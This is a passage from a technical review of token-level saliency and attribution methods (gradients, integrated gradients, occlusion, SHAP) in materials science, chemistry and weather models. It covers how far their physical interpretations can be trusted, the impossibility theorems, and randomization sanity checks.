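# Token-level saliency maps in scientific machine learning and how far their physical interpretations can be trusted

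## What a token-level saliency map is and what scientists infer from it

A saliency map scores each part of a neural network's input by its influence on a single prediction. The technique became well known in image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that labels photographs, computed the derivative of a label's score with respect to every pixel, and displayed the sizes of those derivatives as an image. They could use the bright areas to locate the object in the photograph.

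Scientists now do much the same with networks that predict whether a molecule will dissolve, whether a crystal is a metal, or what the atmosphere will look like tomorrow. Many of these networks take their input in small units called tokens, and a token-level saliency map gives each token a score. Any such score is called an attribution, and a saliency map shows attributions computed from a gradient. Researchers often give the high scores a physical interpretation, but it is unsettled whether this is justified. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), a review of AI in materials research, still lists making explanations faithful, stable and consistent with physical mechanisms as a challenge.

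### Tokens and embeddings

Molecules are usually written as text in SMILES, a notation that represents each molecule as a line of characters. Acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`, which a simple tokenizer (the program that splits up the input) divides into seven tokens: C, C, an opening parenthesis, an equals sign, O, a closing parenthesis and O. Only four of these are atoms. The parentheses mark a side branch and the equals sign marks a double bond, so a score on one of them does not belong to any single atom. *XSMILES* (Heberle, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a drawing tool designed to address this problem. One of its examples is `[N+]`, a charged nitrogen, where the two brackets and the plus sign are separate tokens whose scores are not necessarily informative about the nitrogen. SMILES also cuts each ring open and marks the cut with a pair of digits, so two atoms that share a bond can be far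 apart in the string. In one molecule, Heberle and colleagues found similar scores on ring tokens from distant parts of the string, and they took this as a hint that the model had learned something about the ring itself.

One way to give a crystal to a language model is to describe it in English. Robocrystallographer is a program that applies fixed rules to a crystal structure and writes a description of its symmetry, its bonding and the neighbours of each atom. *LLM4Mat-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for language models on materials, uses it to produce these descriptions. The one for mercury oxide begins with HgO "crystallizes in the orthorhombic" Pnma space group. *Toward Accurate Interpretable Predictions of Materials Properties within Transformer Language Models* (Korolev and Protsenko, 2023) uses such descriptions as input to MatBERT, a language model pretrained on materials-science papers.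 MatBERT's tokenizer splits HgO into Hg and O, and Pnma into Pn and ma. It splits Rb₂IrF₆Hg into Rb, 2, Ir, F6 and Hg, so a high score on F6 could reflect either the fluorine or the six.

A patch-based weather model treats each patch of a regular grid as one token. If the grid has temperature, pressure, humidity and two components of wind at every point, a patch of four by four points holds 16 × 5 = 80 numbers.

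The network then turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. For text, it looks up the vector in a learned table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. For a weather patch, it typically multiplies the patch's 80 numbers by a learned matrix. A patch whose temperature rises by a tenth of a degree is still a weather patch, and the chain rule carries a gradient back through the matrix to temperatures and wind speeds. But there is no character halfway between C and O, so slightly changing the embedding of C gives a vector that represents nothing in chemistry, although the network can still process it.

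### Five ways to score a token

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the embeddings of the $n$ tokens and $f(x)$ the output, which has to be a single number, such as a predicted band gap (the energy an electron needs to reach a state in which it can conduct), the probability of the label "metal", or the forecast temperature at one place and hour. A different choice of $f$ gives a different map.

The plain gradient is

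$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient measures how fast the output would change if the embedding of token $i$ moved by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it by analogy to a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, in which the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding input matters. Near any given input, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear model with the gradient in place of $w$. This approximation can fail farther away, and the gradient can be zero where the output has levelled off, even for a token that did much to raise it.

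Gradient times input is the dot product

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i.$$

This approximates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. It extrapolates from the slope at one point, which is exact for a linear model but generally not for others.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaced the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight path. Their method, integrated gradients, is

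$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $b$ is the baseline, a reference input that is supposed to carry no information, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 steps. The scores of all the tokens add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, so the method answers an accounting question: how should one divide the gap between this prediction and the baseline prediction among the tokens? What counts as "no information" is up to the user. Korolev and Protsenko took the padding token, which fills unused space at the end of a text. Others take a vector of zeros or the average embedding, and the scores change with the choice.

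Occlusion needs no gradient at all:

$$o_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with token } i \text{ masked}).$$

Occlusion compares two actual predictions, one from the original input and one with a blank in the token's place. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of a photograph and watched how the classifier's output changed. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the same idea to words, phrases and units inside the network. Heberle and colleagues describe a variant for SMILES, which they use with a model that predicts how strongly a chemical builds up in fish. Their variant replaces the token under study with other tokens from the vocabulary and subtracts the average of the resulting predictions from the original one.

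SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, comes from game theory. Shapley values are a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players, and here the tokens are the players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all tokens, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the tokens in $S$ are known. The SHAP value of token $i$ is the average change in the expected output when that token is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the tokens one at a time. An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset of tokens, and a text of 30 tokens has about a billion subsets, so software has to approximate it.

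The five methods disagree even on toy functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input one half, because neither raises the output alone. Occlusion gives each input 1, because removing either reduces the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients, their own method, on other grounds, but concede that choosing between its answer and the Shapley answer here is "somewhat subjective".

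Papers on transformers (the architecture behind most language models) often print heat maps of attention weights, which differ from saliency scores. Each weight is the share that one position's vector receives in an average inside a single layer. As Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues note in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), these weights do not directly measure how much an input token influences the output. That influence also depends on what the vectors contain and on what every later layer does with them.

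### From a vector to one number

A token's embedding may have hundreds of coordinates, and the gradient has one entry for each. Colouring a token requires a single number, so the entries have to be combined, and how they are combined can reverse the ranking of tokens.

Suppose token A has embedding (1, −1) and gradient (3, 3), and token B has embedding (1, 1) and gradient (1, 1). A's gradient has length √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24 and B's has length √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so A ranks higher by gradient length. By gradient times input, A scores 1 × 3 + (−1) × 3 = 0 and B scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, so B ranks higher.

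Both rankings are correct. Liu and colleagues prove that the length of the gradient gives the largest change in output that a small change of fixed size to the embedding could produce in any direction. For A, the output rises steeply in some direction. Gradient times input measures change only along the line from the embedding to zero. For A, that line is at right angles to the gradient, so moving the embedding along it does not change the output at first.

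The same reversal occurs in real models. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) includes a film review in which "eastwood" scores highest by gradient length, lowest by gradient times input and in the middle by integrated gradients. Someone who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could not tell from these scores whether the example supported that suspicion.

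Simonyan and colleagues used another reduction, the largest absolute entry across a pixel's colour channels. Some researchers take the plain mean, in which positive and negative entries cancel, so a gradient of (3, −3) has a mean of zero but a length of 4.24. In *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiply the embedding and gradient entry by entry, then take the length of the result. For the toy tokens, this gives (3, −3) for A and (1, 1) for B, with lengths of 4.24 and 1.41. A again scores higher than B, although the method uses the same embeddings and gradients as gradient times input. Because a length has no sign, this kind of map cannot show whether an atom raises or lowers the predicted band gap.

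Gradient length also depends on the scale of the embedding coordinates, which has no physical meaning. Multiplying one coordinate by ten in every embedding and dividing the weights that act on it by ten leaves every prediction the same, but makes the gradient's entry for that coordinate ten times smaller. The product of embedding and gradient does not change.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Because there are many ways to score tokens, we need a standard for judging the scores. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, which for a crystal or a molecule means how closely the highlighted tokens match those an expert would highlight.

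An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and they want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests. This rule is strict but seems right, and it means that a chemical saliency map should not be trusted just because it highlights what a chemist would have highlighted. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) adds experimental support. Training objectives that constrained a model's attributions made its explanations more plausible. But in a controlled setting with shortcuts (clues that predict the label in the training data for no good reason), more plausible explanations did not imply that the model relied less on the shortcuts.

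Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in predicted probability from deleting the highlighted tokens, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop from deleting all the other tokens, and a small drop is good. Infidelity is the error in using the attributions to predict how the output will respond to changes in the input.

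A map can satisfy sufficiency but fail on comprehensiveness. Suppose a crystal description mentions oxygen twice, in the formula and in the sentence on bonding, and the model can recognise an oxide from either mention. A map that highlights only the formula does perfectly on sufficiency, because the formula alone preserves the prediction. It fails on comprehensiveness because removing the formula leaves the other mention, which also preserves the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general definition leaves open exactly what an explanation claims about the model, and that the explanation's intended use has to determine this.

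### From highlighted tokens to physics

In materials science the use is usually a physical reading, and the same highlights may invite more than one.

Local electronic structure means the electronic states set by an atom and its near neighbours. In many metal sulphides, the states at the edges of the band gap come mostly from the p orbitals of sulphur mixed with the s and p orbitals of the metal. If a map for such a compound highlights the sulphur atoms and their bonds to the metal, a materials scientist may well infer that the network has learned this mixing. They may infer the same when a map of a text description highlights element symbols or words like "tetrahedral" that describe an atom's immediate surroundings.

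A transport pathway is the connected route through a material along which ions, charge or heat move. In a solid battery electrolyte, lithium ions hop from site to site, and the conductivity depends on whether the sites connect across the whole crystal and on the difficulty of the hardest hop. A chain of highlighted atoms can look like such a route. The hardest hop is roughly analogous to the smaller input in the toy function above, so one method might highlight only the bottleneck and another the whole chain. The atoms that line the route also have electronic states, which makes it hard to separate a pathway interpretation from an electronic one.

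Either reading conflates three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the output is sensitive to the token, meaning that this model's output for this input would change if the token's embedding changed. A correctly computed gradient establishes this for tiny changes, almost by definition, and anyone can check it by moving the embedding slightly and rerunning the model. To test a change from one real token to another, someone has to substitute the token and rerun the model.

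Researchers need more evidence to show that the model relies on what the token stands for. "Octahedral" stands for a particular arrangement of six neighbours around an atom, but if octahedral sites in the training data occur mostly in oxides, the network may be using the word as a sign of oxygen. Wang and colleagues found a similar case when they applied SHAP to a simpler model, a support vector regression that works from averaged properties of the elements. A larger share of atoms with a first ionization energy between 12.2 and 14.9 electronvolts raised the predicted band gap. They attributed this largely to compounds rich in oxygen and nitrogen, which tend to have wide gaps anyway, so the model may be using the ionization energy feature to detect oxygen. To establish reliance, researchers have to vary the property while holding fixed the others that usually occur with it, or reword the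 description without changing its meaning. They also have to check that the scores depend on what the model learned in training.

The strongest claim is that nature works that way. Tests on the model alone cannot establish this, because a model can actually rely on an artefact of its data. For example, density functional theory, the standard approximate method for calculating electronic structure, often underestimates band gaps, and a network trained on its results can learn those errors. Oviedo, Lavista Ferres and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Materials Science and Chemistry*, treat model explanations as a source of hypotheses and hold that physical insight requires follow-up experiments or explicit causal modelling. For a band gap, that could mean making or simulating a variant of the material that differs, as nearly as possible, only in the highlighted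 feature.

The band-gap maps of Wang and colleagues show how easily a model's sensitivity can be read as a fact about nature. Their graph neural networks, which take atoms and bonds as inputs instead of text tokens, were trained on 1,705 materials with measured band gaps. In SnGeS₃, the bonds from sulphur to tin and germanium scored high. In K₂Ag₂SnSe₄, the better models gave no high score to any bond involving potassium, which contributes little to the states at the band edges. Wang and colleagues state that their scores reflect "local sensitivity of intermediate representations rather than electronic-state contributions". Yet they also conclude, because different networks agree, that the models have learned something in line with physical intuition rather than spurious associations. That inference is weak, because networks trained on the same data may agree by learning the same shortcut.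 The two materials were also chosen because all the models predicted them well, and compounds of sulphur and its chemical relatives dominate the data.

People also draw the same inference from attention maps, where it has less support. *Transformer-based prediction of two-dimensional material electronic properties under elastic strain engineering* (2026) presents a heat map centred on shear strain as a reflection of "the underlying physics of strain coupling". A plot of the data in that paper is better evidence, showing a median shear strain of 1.2% for materials with a direct band gap and 6.6% for those with an indirect gap. In language models, large attention weights can matter very little. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts experiments in which researchers removed some of the most prominent attention heads, the units that compute the weights,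 with negligible effect on performance.

Not everyone accepts that this applies to materials. *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025) compares attention scores with SHAP on thin films of lead titanate, a ferroelectric (a material with a built-in electric polarization that a voltage can reverse), and reports that attention is highly efficient at identifying meaningful structural features. Even if it is, a feature can be meaningful to a physicist without driving the model's output. Showing that a particular pattern of domains governs switching in the real film would require altering the pattern and measuring the switching again.

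## What mathematics says an attribution can and cannot show

A network's output often stops responding to an input that did much to raise it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 average the slope over the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

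This flattening, called saturation, is easy to run into with a classifier. If a network gives a crystal a 99.9% probability of being a metal, the probability can hardly rise further, and its gradient is tiny for every token, including the tokens that made the network so confident. Taking the gradient of the raw score, before the network converts it to a probability, removes this cause, but units deeper in the network can still saturate.

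Sundararajan and colleagues regard the zero as a defect because they require a feature to get a nonzero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the prediction differs too. But the zero correctly describes the effect of a small change in x, since moving x from 2 to 1.9 does not change the output. The score of 1 therefore does not mean that a slightly larger x would raise the output.

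### Two defensible answers for one function

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions for the same function. One example is min(a, b), the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, b, so the attributions are (0, 1), while Shapley values split the credit equally, (0.5, 0.5).

Suppose two stretches of pipe with capacities a and b are joined end to end, and b is the smaller, so that the flow is min(a, b) = b. An engineer deciding which stretch to widen should choose b, but one asking which stretches the flow depends on should name both, because closing either one stops it.

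*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that Shapley values with a baseline and integrated gradients are each the only method that satisfies a certain list of reasonable rules, given some technical conditions. Most of the rules are on both lists. For example, an input that the function ignores must score zero, and the scores must not depend on whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The lists differ in one rule. The list for Shapley values says that if the output never falls when an input rises, raising that input must not lower its score. The list for integrated gradients says instead that if the function depends only on the sum of its inputs, and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the inputs.

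Integrated gradients and Shapley values each break the rule that the other satisfies. If b stays at 1 in the pipe example and a rises from 0.5 to 3, the flow rises from 0.5 to 1, but the integrated-gradients score of a falls from 0.5 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.5. To show Shapley values breaking the other rule, Sundararajan and Najmi use (a + b)³ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients split this into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, whereas Shapley values split it into 170 and 46.

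Such disagreements also arise with ordinary functions. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) points out that max(a, b), the counterpart of min, arises naturally in networks built from ReLUs. It also considers products with one squared factor. Kinetic energy, ½mv², has this form. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign one third of the energy to the mass and two thirds to the speed, while Shapley values assign half to each, and no measurement of a moving body could determine which split is correct.

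### How the baseline changes the answer

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. In the table, the function min(a, b) and the input (3, 1) stay fixed, and only the baseline changes.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (3, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
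| (5, 5) | 5 | (0, −4) | (−1, −3) |

Input a's share of the credit ranges from all to none. In the last row, b is below its baseline value and lowers the output, so its score is negative.

Sundararajan and Najmi see this flexibility as useful. If a bank refuses someone a loan, a baseline with the applicant's age will give age a score of zero, so the explanation will focus on things the applicant can change. A materials scientist could similarly compare the description of an oxide with that of the corresponding sulphide. With integrated gradients, every token that the two descriptions share in the same position would score zero, and the other scores would add up to the difference between the two predictions.

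In practice, the baseline is usually less meaningful. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding for text because, they say, training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, but they concede that it is not a valid input. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, they set all atom and atom-pair features to zero, which describes no molecule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other reference inputs in use, including the average of the data, random training examples, a blurred image and a paraphrase of a sentence. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that a study should report them with its heat map.

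SHAP requires a similar decision about what replaces the inputs it treats as unknown. One option is to average the model's output over the examples in the data that share the known values. This can give credit to an input that the model does not use. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the function is y² and the data consist almost entirely of the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), with a very rare point (5, 5). The output at (5, 5) is 25, compared with an average of 2.5. Knowing x = 5 is enough to identify the point, so x gets half of the difference, 11.25, even though the function does not contain x.

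The more common option is to draw the unknown inputs from the data without regard to the known ones. An input that the model ignores then scores zero, but an input that scores zero may still affect the model's output. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function on a ring-shaped set of data points that clearly depends on both of its inputs, yet the SHAP value of one input is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because the calculation combines coordinates from different points and so evaluates the function off the ring, where they could choose its values to make the terms cancel.

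A simple change to the calculation makes it provably safe to discard an input whose SHAP values are small on average. The change is to shuffle each column of the data independently, compute the SHAP values on the shuffled rows, and average their absolute values. For crystals, though, the shuffled rows would include combinations of elements and structures that do not exist, and a large average might come only from those.

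### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

The examples so far show that different attribution methods measure different things. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the scores can show how a model's output changes when one input changes a little and the others stay the same.

Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline:

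$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Here $X$ is drawn from the baseline distribution, which for integrated gradients is usually a single point. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, input $j$ gets the score the method would give it for $f_j$ alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The plain gradient is not complete, and neither is occlusion, which gave two inputs scores of 1 each for a function whose output was 1.

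Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether slightly warmer air in one patch of a weather map would raise or lower the temperature a network predicts somewhere else. The forecaster has to choose between these two hypotheses after seeing the attribution scores.

A case with one input is enough to see what goes wrong. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose that the question is about inputs between 0.8 and 1.2. Consider these two models:

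$$f_{\text{up}}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 - t/4 & t \le 0.8 \\ t & t > 0.8 \end{cases} \qquad f_{\text{down}}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 + t/4 & t \le 0.8 \\ 2 - t & t > 0.8 \end{cases}$$

Near the input, one model's output rises and the other's falls. But both models output 1 at the input and 1 at the baseline, so any complete method gives them the same score, 1 − 1 = 0. The shared score can also be nonzero. If we set both outputs at the baseline to −4 and draw new straight lines from there to the old values at 0.8, both models score 1 − (−4) = 5.

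The general proof works the same way. We can fix any behaviour near the input and make the model a straight line beyond that region, where the baseline has some weight. Tilting the line changes the average prediction over the baseline, and therefore the score, without affecting anything near the input, so any score is possible. With many inputs, linearity reduces the problem to the single input in question.

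Any rule for turning scores into answers, even a randomized one, receives identical scores from the two models, so it must answer "rising" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is right about the rising model with probability $p$ and right about the falling one with probability $1 - p$. The success rates that a rule can guarantee for the two hypotheses therefore add up to at most 1, so no rule that uses the scores can guarantee a higher total than a coin toss that ignores them.

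The assumptions are mild. The baseline must have some weight outside the region of interest, and the model family must be rich enough to contain the tilted lines, as ReLU networks are. The proof covers continuous inputs, such as the temperatures in a weather patch. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it extends to discrete inputs that take more than a few values.

The theorem concerns what one can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes describe it as a proof that the two properties are incompatible, which is wrong because SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

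The plain gradient can always distinguish a nearly flat model from a clearly sensitive one if the range around the input is small enough, whereas complete and linear methods can fail however small the range. The saturation example also illustrates this failure, since the score of 1 reflects a rise that ended well before x = 2. Over a wider range, the gradient can fail too.

A guarantee has to hold for the worst case, and a trained network may be nothing like $f_{\text{up}}$ or $f_{\text{down}}$. Bilodeau and colleagues address this first by showing that, for some very simple polynomials with a random coefficient and a range of baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they used the scores to predict whether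 raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all tests. Gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

These experiments are evidence that the theorem matters in practice, but they are weaker evidence about chemistry or weather. Each image feature was a single pixel, which seldom matters much by itself, whereas a token may be a whole word or a patch of 80 numbers. None of the eight datasets included molecular strings or crystal descriptions.

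### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose specifying the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, to test whether the output depends on a group of features, one randomly changes those features, runs the model on each altered input, and concludes that it does if any output changes by more than a set threshold.

Testing a model by running it repeatedly with changed features has a guarantee if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change with its input. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are calculated to be enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the features, with a success rate above 90% and no false alarms. The same limit does not provide such a guarantee for complete and linear methods. The number of runs grows exponentially with the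 number of features that change together, so nobody could search a long text this way without first narrowing the question.

Most of the work is narrowing the question until it can be tested. "Does the model use coordination?" is too vague. "Does the predicted band gap move by more than 0.1 electronvolts when 'tetrahedral' replaces 'octahedral' and every other word stays the same?" can be answered with two runs per crystal. The answer is a fact about the model, not the material, and it holds whatever a heat map of the same sentence looks like.

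### Inputs that carry the same information

Querying works because it can include inputs that never occur in the data. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, and consider three models: f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2. They make the same prediction for every example, so they score the same on any measure of accuracy on such data. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values both give attributions of (1, 0) for the first model, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for the third.

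Each of the three maps describes its own model exactly. The model f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ also makes the same predictions, but its scores are (3, −2). A researcher who had only this model might report that x₂ lowers the property.

The training method determines which of these models we get. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours the even split, because w² + (1 − w)² is smallest at w = ½. The map would then look the same after every retraining, but its evenness would come from the penalty and would not be evidence about the material. The version of SHAP that averages over matching examples gives the two inputs equal scores for all of these models, because either input can be inferred from the other. Its scores therefore don't show which input the model uses.

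Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a general theorem about this problem. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, in cases where some features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
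- It is stable if it is the same for every model, however the training happened to turn out.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP, which is about the sum of the scores.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce two models whose attributions order a pair differently. Suppose j has the larger attribution in model f and k has the larger one in model f′. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for f′. But faithfulness to f′ requires k to be first, which is a contradiction.

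The theorem's proof is almost trivial, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, and its importance depends on how often good models disagree. They prove that disagreement is unavoidable if two features, j and k, are statistically interchangeable. If a model relies more on j than on k, swapping its two inputs produces a model with the same expected error but with the two attributions reversed. If training has no built-in preference between the features, each should rank higher half the time. In one breast-cancer dataset, the order of a pair of features flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

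Giving up any one of the properties removes the contradiction. Someone who needs to explain one particular model can give up stability, and the ranking will then be correct for that model but perhaps for no other. Caraker and colleagues prefer to give up completeness. They train at least 25 models with different random seeds, average the attributions, and report a tie where features are interchangeable. The averaged ranking describes what models of this kind tend to learn from these data, which is closer to what a scientist wants, but it may not describe the model that made the published predictions.

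### Composition and coordination in crystals

This problem can easily arise with composition and coordination (the number and arrangement of an atom's neighbours). If every oxide in a training set has metal atoms with six neighbours in an octahedron, as in magnesium oxide, and every sulphide has metal atoms with four neighbours in a tetrahedron, as in zinc sulphide, then the token O and the word "octahedral" always occur together. One network might predict band gaps from O alone, another from "octahedral" alone, and a third from both. Their predictions would be equally accurate on any test set drawn from the same source.

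Their saliency maps would support different physical interpretations. A map that highlights O suggests that the gap depends on which element supplies the electrons near the band edges, while one that highlights "octahedral" suggests that it depends on how the neighbouring atoms are arranged around the metal. Which interpretation we got would depend on the random seed and the details of training, because nothing in the data favours either one.

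Telling the networks apart requires crystals that break the pattern, such as zinc oxide, an oxide with tetrahedral coordination, and magnesium sulphide, a sulphide with octahedral coordination. A cleaner comparison uses two forms of the same compound. Zinc oxide changes to an octahedral structure under high pressure, which alters its coordination but not its composition. If a network makes different predictions for the two forms, it must be using something other than composition, though not necessarily the word "octahedral", because the symmetry and bond lengths also change.

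In real databases the association is only partial, and part of it is physical, because the relative sizes of the ions help to determine how many neighbours fit around each one. Composition and coordination are therefore not interchangeable in the way that would make their ranking random, and the theorem does not predict how often their order would flip. Measuring that would require retraining the network several times and counting the flips. A consistent order would rule out variation between training runs as a source of error, but the retrained networks could still share a shortcut, because a single letter in a formula may be easier to learn from than a phrase about geometry.

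### What the theorems leave standing

Bilodeau and colleagues published their theorem in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, and no formal reply seems to have appeared. The closest is a follow-up by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, which extends the negative result to gradients and identifies conditions under which explanations work. It defines an explanation as informative if learning it, in addition to the prediction, reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if all one knows is that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth.

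The gradient can still answer very local questions because it gives the exact slope at one point. Without further assumptions, though, it puts no limit on what the function does a short distance away. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative for functions with low gradients and low curvature, and SHAP for shallow trees. For instance, if the slope can change by at most K per unit of distance, using the gradient to predict the effect of a step of length d gives an error of at most Kd²/2. Another remedy is to show that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Researchers who publish a map for one crystal could at least recompute it for slightly altered inputs and report how much it changes.

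Some inferences are safe without any such conditions. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values give zero to any input that the function ignores, so a correctly computed nonzero score proves that the function depends on that input somewhere. The dependence might lie far from any real material, at a point between a sentence and a row of padding tokens. A zero score does not prove that the function ignores the input, as $f_{\text{up}}$ shows. For a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, the baseline fully determines the scores, and SHAP and integrated gradients agree.

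The theorems also do not imply that attributions usually fail on the networks people train. In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) tested graph neural networks that classify items such as papers in a citation network. They added an artificial feature to 95% of the items in one class and 5% of the others, trained a new network, and ranked all the features by the average size of their integrated gradients. The planted feature came first in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, and in the top three in all 11. The test favoured the method because the feature was a strong clue and the zero baseline meant exactly that the feature was absent. It also measured only how often the method finds a shortcut that the network was very likely to use. Measuring how often the method raises a false alarm would require planting features that the network does not use.

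Attributions can also provide clues to check by other means. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to one network for molecules, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours, which a chemist would expect to matter. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, all atoms of the same element with the same number of each type of bond contributed identically to the prediction.

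## Tests that randomize the model or its training labels

A saliency map is evidence about what a network has learned only if the map would look different had the network learned something else. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this for image classifiers. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. If the map stays the same, it does not depend on anything the network learned. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the original network. If the maps agree, they do not depend on how the images relate to their labels.

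### Randomizing the weights

The main experiment used Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map for a photograph, gave random weights to the layer that produces the output, and computed the map again. They then randomized the block of layers below it and continued downward in 17 steps until no trained weights remained. They call this cascading randomization. In a separate version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others, to find out which layers a map depends on. They repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

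Adebayo and colleagues used four measures to compare each new map with the original. Two were versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. One version kept the signs of the scores and the other used absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches of the two maps. The fourth compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a map. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise, and all four results were within 0.005 of zero.

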